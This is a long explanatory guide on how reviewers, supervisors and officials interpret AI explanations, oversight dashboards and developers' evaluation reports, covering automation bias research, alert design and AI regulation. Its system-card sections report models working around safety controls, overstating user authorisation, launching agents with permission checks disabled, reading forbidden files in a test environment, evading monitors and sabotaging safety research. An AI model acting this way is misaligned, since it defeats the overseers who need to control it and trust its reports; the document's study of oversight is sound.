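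Explanations can also help an overseer find things to investigate. Some of Kaur and colleagues' participants saw the spike at age 38 and asked what was happening. Others asked why marital status was the strongest predictor of income, and whether a lender should approve loans on that basis. These participants used the charts to find possible faults and tended to argue against deploying the model.

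Readers' opinions of an explanation are less useful as evidence than a measure of whether it helps them catch mistakes. All three specialists who tried Kathirgamanathan and colleagues' display agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction. The study didn't measure whether any of them caught more mistakes.

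### Questions a lay reviewer can ask

A lay reviewer can test an explanation without understanding how SHAP works. The most useful question to ask the developer is what the display would look like if the explanation were wrong. A developer who has checked the explanation should be able to answer with a test result.

| Display | What to ask for | Reason to distrust the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | The same map after randomising the model's weights | The two maps look alike |
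| Importance chart | A chart from a second method, with overlapping features grouped together | The main reasons change |
| Page of examples | Random examples from several datasets, including ones that activate the feature only moderately | The supposed meaning no longer fits |
| Written reasoning | The model's answer after someone changes the fact that supposedly decided it | The answer stays the same |

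To test whether a fact cited in written reasoning affected the answer, the developer has to change that fact everywhere it appears. Levy and colleagues' sprint example shows that deleting one sentence may have no effect if the same information remains in the question. If an applicant's income supposedly decided a loan, the developer should change the income in the application itself and run the model again, several times if its answers vary.

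A reviewer can also ask how the developer chose the cases shown. A clear heatmap may be the best of a hundred, and a report may print only a few selected passages of reasoning. A random sample of 20 cases, including some where the model was wrong, is harder for the developer to skew. It also lets the reviewer check whether explanations of wrong answers look different from those of right ones. If both look equally convincing, reviewers can't use them to catch the model's mistakes.

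Before accepting clean reasoning as a sign of good behaviour, the reviewer should ask whether training ever rewarded or penalised that reasoning, and whether anyone counted shortcuts by checking what the model did instead of what it wrote. In Google's training run, a count of suspicious words would have fallen sharply while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased.

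## Supervising a model through a live dashboard

A lay reviewer can take days over an explanation, but someone supervising a model in use may have only minutes before the model affects more people. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to recommend decisions on 10,000 claims a week, and a supervisor watches it through a dashboard. Averages at the top show the share of recommendations that later proved right, and a status light turns from green to amber if this share falls below 95%. A list of alerts flags unusual activity. For each claim, the dashboard shows a recommended action, "approve" or "refuse", with a confidence value such as 93% and perhaps an explanation display.

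To stop a fault, the supervisor has to notice it, interpret it correctly, decide what to do and act in time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the supervisor will stop only about two-thirds of faults (0.9⁴ ≈ 66%). If the model handles 10,000 claims a week, a fault that affects 5% of them produces 500 wrong recommendations each week until someone stops it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, divides the work among people who check single cases in real time, people who watch the whole system and people who check that it complies with the rules. In its example of a hiring tool, the person handling an applicant can ignore the AI's assessment, and the other two can switch it off.

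### Averages that hide a failing group

The hiring tool transcribes what applicants say before it assesses them. The main risk in the example is that the transcripts contain more errors for some applicants than for others. If few applicants are affected, the tool's average accuracy will barely change.

The same thing could happen at the benefits agency after a software update.

| Claims | Number per week | Right before the update | Right after the update |
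|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 9,000 | 8,820 (98%) | 8,910 (99%) |
| In other languages | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 690 (69%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,600 (96%) | 9,600 (96%) |

The status light stays green because the average is still 96%, even though weekly errors on claims in other languages have risen from 220 to 310. A separate figure for each group would show the increase.

But tracking many groups creates false alarms. Suppose the dashboard tracks 40 groups and warns the supervisor whenever the model's results for a group are so bad that chance alone would produce them only one week in twenty. On average, two groups will trigger a warning each week even if nothing is wrong. The agency could wait for a second bad week before acting, but if the fault is real, the group suffers another week of errors.

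### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts after seeing many that did not matter. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed research on drug-safety alerts and found that doctors overrode about half in some studies and nearly all in others. Many of those overrides were probably right, since an alert can be irrelevant to the patient. But someone who dismisses alerts all day may also dismiss one that matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts when faults are rare, as with the flagged sessions earlier.

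Making an alarm more sensitive can reduce the number of errors that people find. Suppose the agency's model makes 40 serious errors a day, and the supervisor has seven hours to review alerts at five minutes each. The supervisor has time for 84 alerts and opens them in random order.

| Alarm threshold | Alerts per day | Errors among them | Errors the supervisor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 38 | 8 |
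| Medium | 100 | 32 | 27 |
| High | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The low threshold flags the most errors, but the supervisor never reaches 316 of the 400 alerts. The high threshold leaves the supervisor time to spare but misses half of the errors. These figures assume that the supervisor stays equally careful all day, so alert fatigue would make the low threshold worse. Sorting the alerts to put the most likely errors first would remove much of the problem. The agency could also set a lower threshold for errors that are hard to undo, such as stopping a disabled person's income, and a higher one for errors that cause only short delays.

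### Following wrong advice and missing what the display doesn't flag

People who check a machine too little can make two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition of automation bias by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that covers both. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice, for example by refusing a valid claim because the screen recommends it. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, for example by never opening a mishandled claim while the dashboard light is green.

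Much of the early evidence came from flight simulators. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, people using it missed the problem more often than people who had only their instruments.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of commission errors in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong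 30% of the time, so the study doesn't show how often radiologists make such errors at work.

Clinicians make commission errors with simpler machines too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the wrong diagnosis led to unnecessary drug treatment.

A reliable machine can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a usually reliable system's errors when they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to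 *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work. A supervisor may still be least alert after the dashboard light has been green for months.

### Recent studies of AI advice

Training in AI does not reliably prevent these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

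One group received error-free recommendations and averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other group, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, averaged 73.3%. Since the other three recommendations were sound, the drop on the cases with errors was probably about twice the drop in the overall average. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial didn't test whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study that made this comparison, in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

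AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the rate with advice to 7% and made them more willing to override the advice.

Kahn and colleagues provide rare evidence on future officials. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.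 The paper's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower, apparently because they include rounds in which the AI was right.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to defer to the AI. The difference in deference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the civilians had also taken part three years earlier. The paper concludes that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but judging from the counts, this figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

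The evidence of automation bias is weaker for professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors' notes were much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. But the trial did not plant wrong advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real settings.

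### Green and Chen's risk scores

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how such scores affect people's judgement. They gave 554 online workers profiles of 25 real defendants each and asked how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released. Some participants also saw the prediction of a model that resembled those used in courts. Each answer earned

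score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant did either of these things and 0 if not. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75.

People averaged 0.756 without the model and 0.786 with it, while the model alone scored 0.807. The model helped, but most people would have done better by copying it. Among defendants who went on to comply with the terms of release, people who saw the model wrongly rated 14.8% as likely to break them. The rate was 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. When the model predicted a higher risk than people did unaided, it influenced their estimates more strongly for Black defendants than for white defendants.

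In a second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared different ways of presenting a model's prediction. In the study, 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 judged whether borrowers would repay loans.

| Arrangement | Average score, defendants | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with its prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
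| People who judged first, then saw the prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People with the prediction, then told each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's, though the gain was small. The racial gap in how strongly the model raised their estimates also shrank by 81.5%. Telling people the outcome of each case made their predictions worse, because after the first case many of them moved towards predictions of 0% or 100%. A dashboard that reports every success and failure might cause similar overreactions.

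In both studies, people could not tell how accurate the model was on the cases they had seen. This was true under every arrangement, including when they judged first.

Real judges may instead override a tool's advice too often. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, where a risk tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a trial in which judges followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Frequent overrides don't show that oversight works, because the judges may be rejecting good advice.

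### Confidence values that readers take for accuracy

A confidence value of 93% looks like a 93% chance of being right, but it is one only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 93% of the answers it gives with this confidence are right. To check, the benefits agency could take 1,000 past claims marked 93% and count the correct recommendations. If only 800 were correct, the dashboard should show 80% instead. The agency would need to repeat the check for each important group of claims, because a value that is right on average can be far too high for claims in other languages. Confidence can also stay high for a kind of case that was not in the model's training data.

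Kahn and colleagues tested a simpler signal of confidence by describing some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from the first kind and 4.6% from the second. The civilians' rates for the two kinds barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

The researchers interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. It was sensible for the cadets to give weight to the label, even though it was uninformative. A supervisor could do the same with a confidence value that nobody has checked. "Right in 80% of similar past claims" would be a safer label than "93% confident".

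### What the remedies achieve and cost

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice has the best support. Besides Green and Chen's results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people corrected a model's bad apartment prices better when they had first estimated every price themselves. But judging first takes longer. If a caseworker needs four minutes to judge a claim and one minute to check a recommendation, the time per claim rises from one minute to five. Doing this for a random tenth of claims would raise the average to only 1.4 minutes. Users may also resist it, since *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people give worse ratings to methods that make them deliberate, even when those methods reduce over-reliance.

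Explanations did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's second study. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. An overseer can check an alert that reads "refused because a payslip is missing; see page 3" in seconds, while a list of feature weights takes much longer to check and may not settle whether the refusal was right.

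Confidence values are tempting because they take almost no time to read, but the agency has to keep checking their calibration. Raising the alarm threshold saves supervisors time but makes them miss more faults, so they may welcome the change more than the people affected by those faults.

Making corrections easy may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An agency creates this kind of effort when it demands a written reason for every override but none for accepting the model's advice. It could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of both overrides and acceptances.

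*Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, summarises flight simulator research on reducing automation bias. Holding people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias, but adding a second crew member did not help. People who learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who did not.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

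Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate confirmation matters because pairs who worked together in the flight simulator made the same kinds of error as individuals.

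As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on jobs, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

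One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore have no official standard for a good oversight display. After the new dates, a type of system already on the market can generally stay in use without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly. The European Commission may also limit how Article 14 applies to products whose own safety laws offer equal protection.

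In the meantime, companies must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate these systems, but the amended law does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

### Supervisors without time or authority

A better display may not help a supervisor who can't act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one". The time available for each decision often supports this view. A caseworker who must approve 600 claims in a seven-hour day has 42 seconds for each. No display would let them read a medical report in that time, yet the agency could still tell a court that a human had approved every decision.

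Lack of authority is just as serious. If the supervisor finds the fault that spoils 5% of claims but needs a week to get permission to pause the model, the model will produce another 500 wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if commanders use standard procedures to tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake comes from the commanders, not from automation bias in the soldiers.

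The objection is right about authority but only partly right about time. In the alarm example, changing the display's threshold let the same supervisor find 27 errors instead of 8 in the same seven hours. Changing the display could not, however, give the supervisor the power to pause the model. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but the amendment postponed this duty too.

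Until it applies, a board or regulator can ask how many cases each supervisor handles in an hour, who last paused the system and how long the pause took to arrange. A record with no overrides could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking. To find out which, the agency can insert a few test claims with known errors and count how many the supervisor catches.

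## Getting the right message from a long evaluation report

Someone decides that a model is fit to use before a supervisor monitors it on a dashboard. For the most advanced models, much of the evidence for that decision comes from the developer's own report, often called a system card. An official with one free afternoon will probably read the summary, a chart or two and the pages on a single risk, so what the official learns depends heavily on what the developer chose to put in those parts.

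Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long, with a four-page summary. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity.

### Reading the summary closely

The summary contains dozens of judgements but only one rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and caught it working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. All this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response, and an agent may produce hundreds in a single job. If each job took 200 completions and each incident happened in a different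 job, a rate just below 0.01% of completions would mean incidents in almost 2% of jobs.

Anthropic also reports that its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. A paragraph later, it says the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An official who copies only the first finding into a briefing leaves out that warning. Suppose an old and a new model each misbehave ten times in secret, and the monitor catches nine of the old model's cases but only five of the new one's. The new model would look safer even though it misbehaved just as often.

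Most of the other judgements compare the model with earlier ones, and the choice of earlier model can reverse the message.

| Topic | The favourable comparison | The unfavourable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour overall | Better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 | Slightly worse than Opus 5 |
| Cyber safeguards | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch | More easily triggered than Opus 5's |
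| Accuracy on factual questions | Ahead of all Claude models except Mythos 5 | Slightly below Mythos 5, within the error bars |

Anthropic printed both columns, including the worse one. But a salesperson could quote only the middle column, and a critic only the last, and both would be accurate. A buyer needs a comparison with the model it uses now, while a regulator may need to know whether the rate of harm is acceptable, which a comparison between two models cannot show.

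A trend can also be a misleading baseline, because a model can be on trend even when the trend itself has steepened. Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low, partly because the model's ability to speed up the company's research is "in line with current trends". Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's scores on a composite index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

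The official also has to check which version Anthropic tested. In the company's standard safety tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. On Anthropic's own chat website, extra safety instructions improved its handling of such requests. A company that builds a product on the model without those instructions can't count on the improvement.

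### Following a claim to its evidence

The appendix to this card contains only the questions from interviews about the model's welfare and a blocklist for the test Humanity's Last Exam. The interview questions help readers check one claim in the summary, that the model has a mildly positive view of its own circumstances, because leading questions could produce that answer. An official who expects the appendix to contain the evidence behind the summary, and checks nothing else, would verify none of the claims about danger to the public.

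The safety evidence is in the numbered sections. During outside testing, for example, the model exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. The summary describes this incident in one sentence and rates it as low severity, while the fuller account starts on page 96. The argument for the overall alignment rating starts on page 42. An official can use the contents list to check two or three such claims in an hour.

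A check of this kind would have caught an error in the card for the previous models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected that card's summary, which had called the alignment risk "low" although section 2.4 called it "very low". In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". Anyone who compared the uncorrected summary with September's would have seen no change.

A report's message can also change after its release. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A board that approved the model on the first day would not have seen that caveat, so it helps to record which version of a report a decision relied on and to check the change log later.

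### A headline chart that leaves out a bad result

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it published a short post with a chart of the overall level of misaligned behaviour. The text beside the chart described Mythos 5's level as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, points out a much less comforting result in the full card. AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at handling self-harm risks and at resisting hidden instructions in the material it reads. Simula's researchers say Anthropic disclosed these declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and call this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

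The chart and AISI's result can both be accurate. The chart covers Anthropic's own automated assessment, while the sevenfold increase comes from separate tests by an outside body. Even if a developer averaged the two together, the increase might hardly show. If the average covered 20 kinds of behaviour and one rose from 1% to 7% while the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

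Simula's article has a similar weakness. It gives the ratio without the two rates, so readers can't tell how common the behaviour is. Simula also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors'. An official who marks down a company for disclosing a bad result may favour one that leaves such results out.

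### Transcripts and test methods

Many reports print a few exchanges with the model. These can show what a failure looks like far better than a percentage can, but not how often it happens. If 100 of a developer's 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, the developer could use real transcripts to fill a report with either alarming examples or charming ones.

Random selection prevents this, but it tends to miss rare failures. If 1% of transcripts show misbehaviour, a random sample of 20 will miss it about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). An official should therefore ask for both a random sample and the worst cases the developer found, each clearly labelled, along with the number of transcripts searched to find the worst cases.

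The methods section can change the meaning of a score. Anthropic tested whether its September model could run a campaign to manipulate people. A version without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared too easy to measure the model's limits and used simulated targets instead of people. Those are good reasons for caution, but they would apply equally to a low score, so an official can ask whether the company would have accepted one as reassuring.

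Earlier in the year, METR (2026) made a similar objection to Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had based its conclusion about automated research partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but an official who read only that conclusion would have had no reason to suspect this.

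Benchmarks have hidden problems as well. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings for the European Commission's research service. They report that it is often hard to find out who made a benchmark, when and how. They also cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks rise strongly with general ability. A better safety score may therefore show that a model is more capable rather than safer.

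### One assessment and several possible headlines

In METR's November assessment, most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describe several figures that a writer could have put first.

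| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own work speed with AI, from informal polls | 12 times as fast |
| Growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The poll result measures something different from the others. People who write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run, and many of their extra experiments may lead nowhere. The 1.9 figure also depends on its baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is. But newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

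Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave only one figure for the finding, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This is a fair summary, but it leaves out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks, so a legislator could easily take it to cover everything an AI company does.

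Saying only that a result is below a threshold can hide how close it is. In August, Anthropic publicly described AI's boost to its research as significant, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Calling that "less than two" is accurate but makes it sound as if the company has passed a test. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

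### What redaction removes

For this assessment, METR's staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay them, but it had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for reaching them. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. Some descriptions are vague because clear ones would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

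A table like this shows readers where the gaps are, which is far better than an unmarked omission, but it can't show what conclusion the missing evidence supports. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an example in which METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. An official must either trust METR on this point or find a way to see the evidence.

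Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This reason deserves some weight, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk under study. Removing the information also protects the company's commercial lead. A regulator with the power to demand documents could read the full version in confidence, and Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena it.

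The amount of redaction matters less than whether a conclusion depends on the redacted material. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, its public report left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. The redactions in the Anthropic assessment, by contrast, removed most of the argument.

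### How officials read evidence

Few experiments have tested officials as readers, and none of those used AI reports. The most useful may be Toma and Bell's (2022) *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, which asked US government staff and members of the public how much they valued public programmes that differed in impact. The government sample was 192 federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

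Toma and Bell measured sensitivity as an elasticity, the percentage rise in a programme's perceived value for each 1% rise in its impact. An elasticity of 1 means perceived value rises in proportion to impact. They then tested two decision aids. One showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted a programme's total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. The last column of the table shows how many times more valuable a programme would seem if it had ten times the impact of another (10 to the power of the elasticity).

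| Readers | Elasticity | Perceived value of ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| Officials with an aid | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Public | 0.21 | 1.6 times |
| Public with an aid | 0.42 | 2.6 times |

The officials were more sensitive than the public, but both groups responded far less than proportionally, and the aids helped both by almost the same amount. A test on the public would therefore have predicted the aids' benefit to officials quite well, but underestimated how well officials do without them. One experiment can't establish that this holds for other displays. If it does, a report could help by putting the new model's failure rate beside the old one's and converting both into expected failures per year in the service the official oversees.

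The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that policymakers who were more familiar with a programme's subject were more sensitive to its impact, but those who reported more experience of evaluation were not. A health official who is good at reading drug trials may therefore lose that advantage with a report on coding agents. People also felt much more certain after using the aids.

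Other studies show that officials want evidence and respond to it. In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, 900 Brazilian municipal officials were willing to pay about $36 on average to learn the results of an evaluation of an early childhood programme, and tended to update their beliefs afterwards. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme adjusted their views when they saw that it did not work.

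Politicians find it harder to accept evidence on a question that divides their parties. In 2019 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues published experiments in which Danish politicians' existing attitudes biased how they interpreted evidence about public and private suppliers of services. More evidence increased this bias, though the researchers had expected the opposite. A legislator who has campaigned for or against AI regulation may read a system card with the same bias, and 200 extra pages may only give them more material to support the view they already hold.

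Officials can also misread graphs on less political points. Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues (2020), in *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding*, tested 110 people from the intended audience of the climate panel's reports, including decision-makers in government and other organisations. They tended to read an intuitive graph correctly, but a counter-intuitive one systematically led them to the opposite of the right conclusion, and they were still confident, as a guest post for Carbon Brief explains. A regulator can't detect this kind of error by asking officials whether they understood.

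Another IPCC graph, of future temperatures, combines uncertainty about what people will do with uncertainty about how the climate will respond. Rosemarie McMahon and colleagues reported in 2015 that readers had trouble telling the two apart. A forecast of AI harm can also combine uncertainty about people's choices with uncertainty about the model. A regulator can narrow a wide range by requiring certain safeguards if the range is wide because nobody knows which ones companies will use, but may need more research first if the cause is that nobody understands the model.

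Some officials may also lack the arithmetic skills that report writers assume. In 2012 the Royal Statistical Society asked British MPs for the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. Fewer than half gave the right answer, 25%, and only about half did when the society repeated the test a decade later. Working out the combined effect of safeguards can require the same multiplication. Two filters that each stop 90% of attacks will together let through 1% if they fail independently, but up to 10% if they fail on the same attacks. A report should give the combined figure and the assumption behind it.

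### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules. It is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a model report before releasing a model. In it, they must explain why they consider the risk acceptable, how they ran and scored their tests, and how the results compare with earlier versions and, where possible, with people.

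To address selective use of transcripts, the Code also requires developers to supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, plus any runs that materially affect how someone would understand the risk. The AI Office can ask for more, and may often need to, because if a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five random samples will miss the problem about 95% of the time. The public gets much less, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

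California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. These descriptions resemble METR's table, although METR produced that under its own agreement with Anthropic. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it is unclear whether this covers a misleading chart of accurate numbers.

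New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's approach closely. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so officials can't yet rely on it.

STREAM, a voluntary standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, comes closest to setting out how a report should present its evidence as well as what it should contain. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer that follows it explains how each test relates to a real threat, how the developer prompted the model, how people performed on the same test and how the results led to the conclusion. STREAM also provides a template, so an official can find the same information in the same place in every report that uses it.

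None of these rules specifies where a chart's axis should start, which result a summary should put first or how to test whether officials understand it. A developer could follow all of them and still open its report with a reassuring average and not mention a sevenfold rise in one kind of misbehaviour until page 100.

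## Choosing a display and testing it on its readers

A developer or regulator could test a display on its readers in a few weeks, even if no rule requires it. Suppose a health authority runs a chatbot that answers patients' messages and passes emergencies to a nurse. The developer has tested the current version and a new one, version 2, on the same 2,000 messages, and the authority's board must choose which version to use.

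### From a decision to a tested page

The designer should begin by naming the decision the board has to make, such as whether to replace the current version, keep it or ask for changes. That decision determines what the page needs to show, while a goal like "inform the board about safety" is too vague to guide a design. Missing an emergency is far worse than giving the wrong opening hours, so the board needs a separate number for each kind of error.

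Next, before drawing anything, the designer writes the questions that a reader must be able to answer:

1. Out of 100 emergencies, how many would version 2 miss?
2. Which version misses more emergencies?
3. Could the difference be due to chance?
4. How well does version 2 handle messages in Polish?

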